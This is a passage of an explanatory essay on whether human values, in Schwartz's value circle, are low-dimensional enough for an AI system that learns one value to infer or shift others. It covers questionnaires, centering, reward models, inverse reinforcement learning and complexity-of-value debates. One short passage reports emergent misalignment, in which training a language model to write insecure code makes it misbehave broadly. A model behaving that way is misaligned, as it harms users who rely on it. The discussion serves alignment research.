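# Is Human Value Structure Low-Dimensional Enough for Learning One Value to Transfer to Others?

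## Values, how they are measured, and the argument for transfer

In psychology, a value is a broad goal, such as security or achievement, that a person uses as a guide across many situations. Values are related to one another, so someone who prizes tradition tends to prize conformity too and to care less about novelty. Personalized alignment aims to adapt an AI system to an individual user's values, but the system can ask only a limited number of questions. If values come in groups, learning one might reveal a good deal about the rest. Training a language model on one value might also change how it handles others. Any such effect is called transfer, whether it helps or harms.

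### What a value is

The most widely used account comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, define basic values as goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and serve as "guiding principles" in a life. Schwartz's original list has ten:

- self-direction: independent thought and action
- stimulation: excitement and novelty
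- hedonism: pleasure
- achievement: success by the standards of one's society
- power: status, and control over people and resources
- security: safety and stability
- conformity: not upsetting others or breaking their rules
- tradition: respect for the customs of one's culture or religion
- benevolence: the welfare of people close to oneself
- universalism: the welfare of all people and of nature

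Schwartz arranges values in a "value circle", with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. The borders between neighboring values are drawn for convenience, like those between colors, and the 2012 paper redraws them to get 19 values.

On this account, the importance of a value relative to the others guides action. Schwartz (2003), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, gives the example of churchgoing, which can serve tradition, conformity, security and benevolence but work against hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. Whether a person goes depends on how important the first four values are to them relative to the other three.

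Marta, an invented schoolteacher, cares about tradition more than almost anything else. She gives weight to custom when she chooses where to live, how to raise her children and what to cook on a holiday. Tradition is one of her values because it influences so many kinds of choices. Several other facts about her are easy to confuse with this value.

An attitude is a judgment about a particular object, such as Marta's opposition to the town council's plan to move the harvest festival to a shopping center. Inferring her values from that attitude is risky because several values can lead to the same attitude. Schwartz describes a survey item on whether giving people more say in government decisions should be a national priority. In nine of eleven samples, support was associated with valuing self-direction and universalism. In Israeli data, the strongest support came from people who put conformity,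 security and tradition first. Schwartz suggests this may be because conservative groups were then protesting that the government ignored them.

She is also orderly and shy. These are personality traits, lasting tendencies to think, feel and act in certain ways. Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, points out that people may explain their actions by their traits but justify them by their values. Marta may say she missed a party because she is shy, but she won't offer shyness as a reason why missing it was right. Values and traits overlap, however. The value of self-direction correlates with the trait psychologists call openness, though when Schwartz and colleagues separated independence of thought from independence of action, only independence of thought accounted for the correlation.

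When Marta says that a colleague was wrong to lie to a pupil's parents, she makes a moral judgment about an act. Only some values underlie such judgments. A man who values stimulation, for example, needn't think that dull people do anything wrong. *Values psychological perspectives* (2015) treats the values that underlie moral judgment as one kind among others, with a more visceral effect on how people feel about a choice.

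Now suppose that Marta asks a chatbot for a toast to her parents' anniversary, gets two drafts and picks the second. Her choice shows a preference, which is a ranking of options in one situation. She may have picked that draft because it mentions the family's customs, or because it was shorter. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) places goals, the concrete ends a person pursues in a given task, below values and above preferences. Information is lost between values and preferences, so an assistant can know someone's past decisions and still miss the priorities behind them. In the paper's example, an assistant handles an academic's email while she is away, and a student asks for a thesis extension after a family emergency. The academic has refused such requests before, to be consistent, so the assistant refuses. She would have said yes,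 because in a case this severe care for the student outweighed the rule.

AI research often skips the distinction between values and preferences. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. Hegemann and colleagues put the shares at 79% and 82%. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) takes a middle position, which seems right: people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences are evidence about values but not identical to them. The strength of that evidence depends on the choice. *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025), which tests whether AI models generalize values or preferences, separates values such as achievement and power from shallow preferences, which concern AI agents and express no deeper commitment.

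### From portraits to scores

Psychologists can't observe values directly, so they ask people about them. Asking people how important "tradition" is to them assumes that they already have abstract opinions about their own values and can report them. The Portrait Values Questionnaire avoids this assumption by describing other people and asking respondents to compare themselves with them. Schwartz (2021) explains in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* that people can recognize their values in such a comparison even if they have never put them into words.

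The European Social Survey uses a version with 21 portraits, three for universalism and two for each of the other values. One tradition portrait, in the wording that the German social science institute GESIS documents, begins "Tradition is important to her" and adds that she tries to follow the customs of her religion or family. Respondents mark how much this person is like them on a six-point scale, from 1 ("very much like me") to 6 ("not like me at all"). Researchers then subtract each answer from 7, so that a higher number means a more important value, and average the items for each value. Marta marks "very much like me" for this portrait, which becomes a 6, and "like me" for the other tradition portrait, which describes someone humble and modest, and this becomes a 5. Her tradition score is the average, 5.5.

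Two items can measure a value only roughly. Schwartz reports that internal consistency, a measure of how well the items for one value agree, averages .57 in the 21-portrait version and .77 for the same ten values in a newer 57-item version. Some of the disagreement is deliberate, because the items cover different aspects of a value, such as wealth and authority for power. But noise in the scores also pulls correlations between values toward zero, so a short questionnaire can make two values look less related than they are.

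### Correlation and centering

A correlation expresses how far two values rise and fall together across people. If person *i* scores *x* on tradition and *y* on conformity, and a bar marks the average over everyone, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

A person who scores above average on both values, or below average on both, adds to the top of the fraction, and a person who scores above average on one and below on the other subtracts from it. The result ranges from −1 to +1.

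The correlation between two values also determines how well one predicts the other. Suppose tradition and conformity correlate at .5, and an observer knows only that Marta is one standard deviation (the usual unit of spread) above average on tradition. The best straight-line guess puts her half a standard deviation above average on conformity. The typical error of such a guess is √(1 − .5²), or .87 standard deviations, compared with 1 for someone who knew nothing about her. So a correlation that most psychologists would call large reduces the error about one person by only 13%.

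Raw ratings distort all this, because people use the scale differently. Some find nearly every portrait very much like them; others stay in the middle. The usual remedy is centering, which means subtracting a person's average rating from each of their scores, so that only relative importance remains. Here is Marta beside two other invented respondents:

| | Average of all 21 ratings | Tradition, raw | Tradition, centered | Self-direction, raw | Self-direction, centered |
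|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 4.6 | 5.5 | +0.9 | 4.5 | −0.1 |
| Jonas | 3.1 | 4.0 | +0.9 | 3.0 | −0.1 |
| Elif | 5.6 | 5.5 | −0.1 | 6.0 | +0.4 |

Marta and Elif have the same raw score on tradition, but that score is high for Marta and slightly below average for Elif. Jonas's raw scores make him look indifferent to everything, but after centering, he gives tradition and self-direction the same relative weight as Marta does. Among these three people, the correlation between tradition and self-direction is +.87 in the raw scores and −1 after centering.

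Real data show a milder form of the same problem. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, examined five samples and found that between 76% and 100% of the raw correlations among the ten values were positive. The dimension along which people's answers varied most correlated with their average rating at .978 to .995. An analysis of raw value ratings will therefore first find people's habit of rating things high. Centering can also change conclusions about particular values. In a meta-analysis of 60 studies that they discuss, power correlates with the trait agreeableness at −.25 in raw ratings and −.57 in centered ones.

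Centering makes each person's ten scores add up to roughly zero, so a high score on one value lowers others. If the ten values have equal spread, this alone makes the average correlation between them −1/9, or about −.11, even without psychological conflict. Borg and Bardi also object that a person's average rating, which centering removes, may be meaningful, since a person who rates many values highly may be more guided by values in general. GESIS recommends centered scores for comparing people's priorities or relating values to other variables. It recommends raw scores for studying how the values relate to each other because, it says, those analyses already correct for rating habits.

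### How AI systems learn from choices

Developers of chatbots mostly collect choices instead of questionnaires. A rater sees a prompt *x* and two answers, A and B, and marks the better one. A reward model learns from many such choices to give every answer a score, *r*. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,A)-r(x,B))}}$$

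*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, assumes that each option has a hidden strength and that observed choices reflect these strengths with some noise. The score is the logarithm of the strength. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the stronger answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. In the notation of *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), this means minimizing the average of −log σ(*r*(*x*, chosen) − *r*(*x*, rejected)), where σ is the S-shaped function on the right-hand side above. Only differences enter the formula, so a reward score, like a centered rating, has no meaningful zero. The score also has no separate components for different values or different people. *A Survey of Reinforcement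 Learning For Economics* (2026) stresses that pooling the choices of many raters does not recover a neutral human preference, because the pooling is itself a rule for weighing people against each other. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) similarly criticizes the training of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chatbot model, because raters considered how helpful, honest and harmless its answers were, but training reduced all of this to one signal.

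Training a language model toward a value means changing its parameters so that its answers favor that value more often. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) lays out the usual method, in which the model writes answers, a reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A developer who wanted a more traditional chatbot could reward answers that give weight to custom. Developers also limit how far training moves the model; *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the aim as balancing expected reward against distance from the starting model. Steering leaves the parameters unchanged. Researchers look for a direction in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, that separates tradition-minded text from other text, and they add this steering vector to the activations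 while the model writes. Either method succeeds if it changes the output, whether or not the model holds tradition dear in the way that Marta does.

### The argument in four steps

The case for transfer between values consists of three premises and a conclusion:

1. People's values vary along few dimensions.
2. Those dimensions are the same across groups.
3. AI systems that learn from people pick up the same structure.
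4. So learning one value gives usable information about others, or moves them in a known direction.

If all this holds, an assistant that notices Marta values tradition can infer that she also values conformity and has little interest in novelty, so it can suggest last year's seaside hotel before she asks.

Each step could fail. It may take more than a few dimensions to describe people's values. Schwartz summarizes his ten values with two axes, self-interest versus concern for others and openness to change versus conservation. But any summary omits some detail, and that detail may be what distinguishes Marta from other traditional people.

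Groups can share the same value structure, meaning that values relate to each other in the same way, even if they differ in how much they care about each value. Marta's village may value tradition more than the capital does, while tradition and conformity go together in both places. But if the same portrait means different things to different groups, or if values that clash in one culture are compatible in another, an assistant that learned the pattern in one country would guess wrong in the next, though a separate map for each group might still work.

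The premise about AI systems assumes that an observer can infer what people value from what they do, an idea Smart and colleagues trace to the economic theory of revealed preference. If raters pick answers for length and tone, a reward model learns to reward length and tone. A language model might also learn the human pattern only as a fact about humans. It could then correctly predict that traditional people dislike novelty while its own behavior follows some other pattern.

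The conclusion can fail even if all three premises are true. Information about a person may exist but be too weak to use, as the 13% above suggests. Whether it is too weak depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do. A dull hotel suggestion would matter less to Marta than a misjudged letter sent in her name. The claim that changing one value moves others in a known direction is about cause and effect, but a correlation across people only compares Marta with her neighbors. It doesn't show what would happen to her taste for novelty if her attachment to tradition grew, and it shows even less about how rewarding a chatbot for respecting custom during training would affect its advice about trying new things. To find out, someone has to change one value and measure the others.

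## What "low-dimensional" can mean

The argument for transfer starts from the premise that people's values vary along few dimensions. A dimension is a quantity that can change while the others stay the same. A place on a map has two, latitude and longitude, and a place in a tall building has a third, the floor. People who call values low-dimensional mean at least four different things:

- few factors: a small number of underlying variables accounts for most of the differences between people
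- few parameters: a learner needs to estimate only a few numbers to know one person's values
- short description: a short text or computer program could state what people value
- one direction: a neural network represents how good something is along a single line in its activations

The premise is that there are few factors. An assistant that can ask Marta only a handful of questions also needs there to be few parameters. The argument doesn't require a short description or a single direction, but people sometimes offer evidence for one of these four claims as if it supported the others.

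### How the four claims come apart

Suppose everyone in a village keeps the same thousand unwritten rules and people differ only in how strict they are. One factor, strictness, explains every difference between them, but an outsider would still have to learn all thousand rules to know what any one villager values. A network could store those rules separately, with no single direction for "good".

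A few parameters can be enough to describe each person's values even when no common factors explain how people differ. Suppose each resident of a city supports three causes out of a thousand and picks them independently of everyone else. There are about 166 million ways to pick three, so 28 yes-or-no questions will identify a resident's causes if each question rules out half of the remaining combinations. But no small set of factors explains how the residents differ, because support for each cause varies separately. The answers also only identify the causes, and explaining what one of them is about might take a book.

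Ratings can have a short description without having a few underlying factors. Suppose stamp collectors rate a thousand stamps using successive digits of pi, each starting from a different digit. A program of a few lines could print everyone's ratings. But a researcher who didn't know the rule would find no factors, because the digits look random, and would have to learn each collector's ratings stamp by stamp.

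A reward model has one direction for "preferred" by design. Its last step usually computes the score by multiplying each activation by a weight and adding up the results. Those weights define a direction, and the score measures how far an answer lies along it. The model would still have only one such direction even if it were trained on raters who disagree in hundreds of unrelated ways.

### Ten values on a circle

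To find how many factors a set of values has, researchers usually start from eigenvalues. For example, suppose two values, tradition and conformity, correlate at .5, and both scores are rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 1. On a graph with tradition on the horizontal axis and conformity on the vertical axis, the points for each person form a cigar-shaped cloud tilted at 45 degrees, running from people who score low on both values to people who score high on both. The variance is 1 + .5 = 1.5 along the length of the cigar and 1 − .5 = .5 across its width.

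These two variances are the eigenvalues. They add up to 2, the total variance of the two scores, so the long direction alone carries 75% of it. In general, an eigenvalue λ belongs to a list of weights *v* that the table of correlations *R* stretches without turning:

$$R v = \lambda v$$

Multiplying the table by weights of 1 for tradition and 1 for conformity gives 1.5 and 1.5, which is the original list with each weight multiplied by 1.5.

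Now place ten values evenly on a circle, 36 degrees apart, much as Schwartz arranges his. Let the correlation between any two different values be 0.4 times the cosine of the angle between them. Neighbors then correlate at .32 and opposites at −.40. The 0.4 is illustrative and comes from no survey. Give each value a weight equal to the cosine of its own angle θ, and the multiplication yields

$$\sum_j r_{ij}\cos\theta_j = 0.6\cos\theta_i + 0.4 \times 5\cos\theta_i = 2.6\cos\theta_i$$

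So 2.6 is an eigenvalue. Weights that follow the sine give a second eigenvalue of 2.6. In the remaining eight directions the circular pattern cancels out, leaving an eigenvalue of 0.6 for each. The ten eigenvalues add up to 10, so the two largest dimensions carry 52% of the variance, compared with 20% if the ten values were uncorrelated.

But 52% overstates how well the values predict one another. Each value has a variance of 1, of which 0.4 comes from the two shared factors and 0.6 belongs to that value alone. The two large directions collect all of the shared variance, 4.0 in total, plus 1.2 of the separate parts that happens to lie along them. Someone who knew exactly where Marta stood on both factors could therefore account for 40% of the variance in any one value. In practice an observer has to estimate her position from her other values, which lowers the figure again. The share of variance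 in one value that the other nine predict is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{1}{\frac{1}{10}\left(\frac{2}{2.6}+\frac{8}{0.6}\right)} \approx 0.29$$

An assistant that knew nine of Marta's values would therefore guess the tenth with a typical error of .84 standard deviations instead of 1. If it knew only one, the most useful would be the value opposite the tenth on the circle, which predicts 16% of the variance and reduces the error to .92.

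The number of dimensions also depends on how much of the variance they must capture. In this example, capturing half the variance in the ten values takes two dimensions, capturing 80% takes seven, and capturing 90% takes nine. Both "two-dimensional" and "nine-dimensional" can therefore be correct descriptions of the same values.

If the 0.4 were 0.8, the values would keep their places on the circle, but two dimensions would carry 84% of the variance, and nine values would predict 75% of the tenth. So how much an observer can infer depends on the size of the correlations as well as their circular pattern. Measurement error lowers correlations. If the 0.4 came from a questionnaire with an internal consistency of .57, the average for the 21-portrait version, the correlation between the underlying values would be about 0.7. Nine perfectly measured values would then predict 63% of the tenth. That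 makes transfer more promising, although an assistant that learns about Marta from a few remarks will also have noisy measurements.

### What everyone shares

Correlations depend on differences between people, so the factors derived from them leave out values that everyone shares, however much people care about them. Suppose a survey included a portrait of someone who wants her children to stay alive, and every respondent marked "very much like me". Because the answers wouldn't vary, the item's correlation with any other item would be undefined. Survey designers also have little reason to include such an item, since the answers wouldn't distinguish one respondent from another.

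Genetics has a parallel. *Thou Art Godshatter* explains that a person is one-half related to a sister, even though chimpanzees share 95% of human genes, because the one-half figure covers only genes that vary within the human species. It leaves out most of what it takes to build a human being, which is common to everyone.

For this reason, a small number of factors is compatible with the thesis that human value is complex. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky stated a strong form of this thesis in *Value is Fragile* (2009), writing that a future without "detailed reliable inheritance" from human morals would contain almost nothing of worth. *Complexity of value*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate takes place, puts the thesis in terms of Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a thing is the length of the shortest program that produces it, so the thesis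 means that no short program can specify what people want.

Arbital's *Complexity of value*, a longer article on a site about AI alignment, supports this with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake. The list includes life, consciousness, health, pleasure, truth, beauty, friendship, justice, freedom, novelty and a good reputation. Some of these look like means to others on the list. Freedom, for instance, might seem valuable only because it often makes people happier. The article answers that a powerful system that cared only about happiness would find more effective ways to produce it, such as creating large numbers of brains fixed at maximum happiness. Most people would reject that outcome, so they must value something besides happiness.

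The thesis also holds that value is fragile. An AI system might have 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte specification of a good life and achieve none of the value, because the missing 50 bytes required someone to be conscious of living that life. LessWrong compares this to dialing a friend's phone number with nine of the ten digits correct, which doesn't reach someone who is 90% similar to the friend.

Arbital acknowledges that there is no central proof that every simple proposal must fail, and offers a counting argument instead. It puts the share of 1,000-byte strings that can be compressed to 990 bytes below 1 in 1,024, and the share is actually below one in a trillion trillion. But this applies to strings picked at random, and evolution and culture didn't pick human values at random. Frankena's list is better evidence, because philosophers have tried for centuries to reduce such lists to one item,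 and the reductions keep implying outcomes that people reject.

If the thesis is right, a system that learns some of the values people share is less likely to generalize to the rest. Arbital contrasts values with factual reasoning, which has a simple core of preferring hypotheses that are simple and fit the evidence. A system that learns to answer many factual questions may learn that core and use it to answer very different ones. Values, on this account, have many independent parts, so a system that behaves well on three kinds of moral problem may fail on a fourth. An assistant that already understands what nearly everyone wants, and only has to learn how a particular person differs from others, has a smaller task. That task would be easier if people's differences depended on only a few factors.

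### The bottleneck argument

Gunnar Zarncke connects the number of dimensions to how hard values are to learn. In *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a LessWrong post from January 2026, he argues that AI systems can learn human values only because evolution compressed human motivation into a small number of channels, so that small genetic changes could alter behavior. The inconsistency of human values would then be a good sign, since compression that loses information produces inconsistencies. Zarncke is confident about the direction of the argument but not about its numbers, which come from a theorem about inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring someone's goals from what they do.

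Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner that watches an expert, such as a driver, without being told what the expert is trying to achieve. They assume that the reward in any situation *s* is a weighted sum of *k* features:

$$R(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + w_2\phi_2(s) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s)$$

For a driver, the features record things like which lane the car is in and whether it has just hit another car. The learner knows the features but not the weights. It adds up how much of each feature occurs in a demonstration, with later moments counting for less, and averages the totals over all the demonstrations. Then it looks for a way of acting that produces the same averages. If all of them match, the learner earns as much reward as the expert, whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng prove that the following number of demonstrations, *m*,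 is enough:

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

Here ε is the acceptable shortfall in total reward, δ is the acceptable chance of failure, and γ sets how quickly later rewards lose importance. Zarncke uses ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, and compares 1,000 features with 10. The formula gives 21 billion demonstrations for 1,000 features and 120 million for 10, a 177-fold reduction that is close to the post's figure of about 200.

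The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The post treats 20 billion as the minimum a learner would need, whereas the theorem gives a number that is enough and doesn't show that a smaller one would fail. The post also describes ε = 0.1 as a 10% tolerance, but it is a 0.1% tolerance. The reward at each step is at most 1, so with γ = 0.99 the discounted total can reach 100. A 10% tolerance would reduce the 21 billion to 2.1 million.

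Most of the saving also depends on how Abbeel and Ng wrote their proof. They require the combined error over all the features to be small, so each average has to be more accurate when there are more features. But they also assume that the absolute values of the weights add up to no more than 1, so if every feature's error is below some limit, the error in the reward is too. Syed and Schapire use this in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007) to get a bound where *k* appears only inside the logarithm, and they believe the same analysis covers Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. The table compares the two bounds at γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, leaving out the approximation errors that Syed and Schapire also allow for.

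| Bound | Tolerance | 10 features | 1,000 features | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng | 0.1% | 120 million | 21 billion | 177-fold |
| Abbeel and Ng | 10% | 12,000 | 2.1 million | 177-fold |
| Syed and Schapire | 0.1% | 108 million | 191 million | 1.8-fold |
| Syed and Schapire | 10% | 11,000 | 19,000 | 1.8-fold |

Abbeel and Ng's own experiments needed far less data than any of these amounts. In a simulated grid with 64 features, the learner approached the expert's performance after a few demonstrations. In a driving simulator with 15 features, it imitated five driving styles, some deliberately dangerous, after one two-minute demonstration of each. The grid experiment does support the direction of Zarncke's argument, because the learner needed fewer demonstrations when the researchers told it in advance which features mattered.

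The bound holds only if the learner already knows the features. These are easy to list for a car, but a learner studying Marta would have to recognize respect for custom in a recipe, a funeral and a school timetable before it could estimate how much weight she gives it. If ten internal signals each combined 1,000 aspects of a situation, describing the combinations would take 10,000 numbers. Abbeel and Ng name the construction of features as an open problem, and Zarncke grants that mapping the bottleneck could still go fatally wrong. If the same features suit everyone, a developer could learn them once, from many people, and then estimate only ten weights for each new user.

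Imitating someone well also doesn't require learning their values. Abbeel and Ng point out that their algorithm may never recover the expert's true reward. Suppose Marta always books a seaside hotel that is both familiar and cheap. An assistant can copy her bookings perfectly without learning whether she cares about familiarity or price. If the hotel then doubles its prices, the assistant has no basis for choosing between it and a cheaper, unfamiliar one.

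One commenter on the post questions the step from evolution to simple values. They argue that even if the brain stem's reward signals are simple, the brain learns from a lifetime of detailed experience, and its values can become as complicated as that experience. A reader of *The Big Picture of Alignment Talk Part 1* asked whether the human genome's small size contradicts the complexity of value. It doesn't have to, because the genome limits only the part of human values that people don't learn from their surroundings.

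Zarncke does propose a test that doesn't depend on these assumptions about evolution. If values have about ten dimensions, an observer who asks people to choose between pairs of options should get steadily better at predicting their choices over the first 150 or so questions, then improve little after that. This result would be direct evidence that human values can be described with few parameters.

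### One direction for "good"

Another commenter on the post cites emergent misalignment as a different kind of evidence that values are low-dimensional. In emergent misalignment, training a language model to do one bad thing, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated ways. The commenter says that one or a few directions in the model's activations often control this effect, and infers that the model's understanding of morality depends on a very small part of the model. There may be more directions than the commenter suggests, since OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that several internal features play a part.

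A reply in the thread argues that even a single direction wouldn't make goodness simple. A language model probably has one direction, or very few, for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it one number, because the number means something only to a system that already knows about trunks, tusks and herds. Similarly, a direction for "good" gives the model's rating of something on a scale it has already learned, but doesn't show how much the model had to learn to build that scale.

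This objection seems decisive against treating one direction as a short description. A small space can also hold many directions. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* describes a hypothetical model with a thousand animal concepts, each with its own direction in a space of only fifty dimensions. Finding a direction for a concept is therefore little evidence of how complicated the concept is or how many others share the space.

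The first commenter largely accepts this, and agrees that the model's concept of goodness must lie in the many weights that the direction activates. But the commenter argues that the size of those weights is limited. A model with eight billion parameters fits into eight gigabytes, including everything else it has learned, so a decent approximation of goodness takes up less than that. Eight gigabytes is still eight million times the size of Arbital's 1,000-byte specification, so the limit is compatible with very complex values. The commenter also guesses that if someone rated all possible actions by how good they are, fewer than ten factors would explain most of the variation, with general goodness as the largest. That is a claim about few factors, but the factors would describe differences between actions instead of people, and the claim would need its own evidence.

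The elephant example also shows why a single direction can be useful, since someone who has seen elephants needs only the word. Beren Millidge (beren on LessWrong) argues similarly that AI developers don't have to specify human values from scratch, because a language model has already learned them as concepts from human writing and training only has to give them priority. This is compatible with Arbital's thesis, which is that a simple goal written in advance would not work. The thesis doesn't rule out a system that learns complex values by studying people, although Arbital adds that nobody yet knows a simple rule for doing so.

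A description can therefore be short if the reader already knows most of what it refers to. A language model has been trained on millions of documents that discuss tradition, so a developer might be able to describe Marta to it with only one number for each of her ten values. Whether fewer than ten numbers would be enough depends on how strongly those values correlate in real people.

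## What questionnaire studies find about the structure of values

In 1973 the psychologist Milton Rokeach concluded from the first large value survey that its 36 values were unlikely to reduce to a smaller number of factors. Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, notes that Rokeach had picked those 36 partly because they correlated little with one another, which helped produce his result. Schwartz instead began by asking which values people are likely to need, predicted which of them would conflict, and then checked the predictions against people's answers.

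### The circle and its two axes

Schwartz derives his ten values from three problems every society faces: people have biological needs, they have to coordinate with each other, and their groups have to survive. Conformity, for instance, comes from the need for people to restrain impulses that would hurt others.

Values conflict or are compatible because of what happens when someone acts on them. A person pursuing personal success often has less to spare for people who need help, so achievement conflicts with benevolence. Following inherited customs tends to keep a person from seeking novelty, so tradition conflicts with stimulation. Benevolence and conformity are compatible because both lead to behavior that a person's close group approves of.

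Working through all the pairs this way arranges the values in a circle. The last column of the table shows what each value has in common with the one below it or, for security in the bottom row, with power in the top row.

| Value | Group | Shared with the next value |
|---|---|---|
| Power | self-enhancement | social superiority and esteem |
| Achievement | self-enhancement | satisfaction centered on oneself |
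| Hedonism | between two groups | pleasant excitement |
| Stimulation | openness to change | interest in novelty and mastery |
| Self-direction | openness to change | trust in one's own judgment, ease with diversity |
| Universalism | self-transcendence | concern for others |
| Benevolence | self-transcendence | devotion to one's own group |
| Tradition | conservation | putting social expectations before oneself |
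| Conformity | conservation | protecting order and harmony |
| Security | conservation | controlling people and resources to avoid uncertainty |

The four groups form two axes. Openness to change lies opposite conservation, and self-transcendence (concern for others) lies opposite self-enhancement (one's own success and power). Hedonism belongs partly to openness and partly to self-enhancement. Schwartz puts tradition and conformity in the same slice of the circle because he thinks they share a single goal, and he places tradition farther from the center.

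### From correlations to a map

To check this order, researchers turn a table of correlations into a map, using a method called multidimensional scaling. Suppose that tradition and conformity correlate at .5, conformity and stimulation at .1, and tradition and stimulation at 0. On the map, tradition and conformity then have to be the closest pair, and tradition and stimulation the farthest apart. A computer places a point for each value, compares the distances with the required order, and moves the points until it can't reduce the errors any further. With three values it will always succeed. Ten values have 45 pairs, and most random tables of 45 correlations wouldn't fit on a flat map, so a good fit is informative. The usual measure of the remaining error is called stress:

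$$\text{Stress} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i<j}(d_{ij}-\hat{d}_{ij})^2}{\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2}}$$

Here *d* is the distance between two values on the map, and *d̂* is the distance closest to *d* that would fit the required order. A stress of zero means every pair is in the right order. Bilsky and Janik, in *The structural organization of human values*, describe the method as central to research on value structure, in part because the map makes it easy to see whether people's answers distinguish two values.

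Schwartz's *Universals in the content and structure of values* (1992) found the two axes in evidence from 20 countries. It also found that most values had a reasonably similar meaning in most of the groups. By 1994 Schwartz had data from 25,863 respondents in 97 samples from 44 countries.

For the 2012 revision, Schwartz and colleagues reexamined 344 maps from 83 countries, looking for single values that might really be two. For example, questions about national security lay near tradition, while questions about personal safety lay closer to power. They ended up with 19 values. Universalism was split into three (concern for people, protection of nature, and tolerance), and security, self-direction, power, conformity and benevolence were each split into two. They also added "face", the wish to protect one's public image, and humility, which older questionnaires had counted as part of tradition.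 The portrait of a humble, modest person that raised Marta's tradition score would now count toward humility.

They then gave a new questionnaire to 6,059 people in 15 samples from 10 countries. In the nine countries that used a six-point scale, a map of 48 items had a stress of .19. Every value had its own region except humility and the wish to avoid upsetting people, which shared one. The analysis started from the predicted circle, which might have favored that arrangement, but other starting positions gave very similar results. The four groups appeared in all 15 samples with no value out of place.

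The expected order of values within the groups held up less well. Benevolence and universalism were reversed in all 15 samples. Schwartz and colleagues tentatively suggest that protecting nature has become a social norm in many countries, which would move universalism closer to conformity.

Confirmatory factor analysis, which tests whether a proposed set of factors can reproduce the correlations between items, gave a more qualified result. With all 57 items, the model with 19 factors scored .869 on a common index of fit, below the conventional threshold of .90. After Schwartz and colleagues dropped nine items and reassigned another, it scored .915 in the samples with a six-point scale and .892 in those with an eleven-point scale. They based these changes on the same data, so the improved scores probably overstate how well the model fits.

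The 2012 map also accounts for .96 of the "dispersion" in the software's output, but this figure refers to the distances on the map, not to how much of the variation in people's values two dimensions capture. Because the method uses only the order of the correlations, a map can fit perfectly even when all of them are tiny. In the previous section's example of ten evenly spaced values, each correlation was 0.4 times the cosine of the angle between two values. If it were 0.04 times the cosine, the map would still have zero stress, but two dimensions would account for only 23% of the variance, barely more than the 20% they would account for if the values were unrelated.

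### Testing the circle within one person

Schwartz explains the circle by saying that a person finds it hard to pursue values such as tradition and stimulation at the same time. A correlation between those two values, however, compares different people. In *Between‐ and within‐person structures of value traits and value states*, Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle (2021) point out that researchers have verified the circle mostly by comparing people, and they call this a simplification.

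Borg, Bardi and Schwartz had already tested whether the circle holds within individual people. Their five samples were 327 psychology students and 69 other university students in Britain, a representative sample of 2,261 British residents, 151 American adults and 75 students in Iran. Their method, unfolding, puts people and values on the same map. The more important a value is to someone, the closer that person's point should be to the value's point. Marta's point would lie near tradition and conformity. Someone who put tradition and stimulation first and cared little about anything else would fit badly, because no point is close to two opposite sides of a circle and far from everything in between.

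With centered ratings, two dimensions were enough in all five samples. The values formed circles, largely in the order that Schwartz predicts, and the people lay scattered inside them.

The order of the values around the circle is better evidence than the circular shape or the low stress. To get a distance, the researchers subtract each centered rating from the top of the scale, such as 6. Borg and Bardi explain that subtracting from a larger number reduces the stress for any data, and eventually produces a ring of values with all the people bunched in the middle. Even 6 is fairly large. If a person's ten scores typically lie one point above or below their own average, the distances will be about 6, give or take 1. Putting every person at the center of a circle with a radius of 6 would then give a stress of only about .16, though that map would contain no information about how people differ.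 But the subtraction doesn't favor any order of the values, so the order has to come from people's answers.

Evidence about Schwartz's explanation also comes from daily life. *Testing the Circular Structure and Importance Hierarchy of Value States in Real-Time Behaviors* collected reports from 374 people about the values behind 13,873 acts, close to when they happened. The circle appeared only for acts that people had chosen to do. This fits the idea that the circle comes from conflicts people experience when they choose, since someone who has no choice doesn't have to prioritize one value over another.

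### How much of the opposition comes from centering

In people's raw ratings, values are hardly ever opposed. Borg and Bardi also analyzed the European Social Survey of 2012, with 54,673 respondents in 29 countries. The correlations among the ten values ran from −.04 to .57, with an average of .27. Centering pushes the average down to about −.11, so it has to turn many positive correlations negative. If all ten values have the same spread and the same average correlation with the others, a raw correlation *r* becomes

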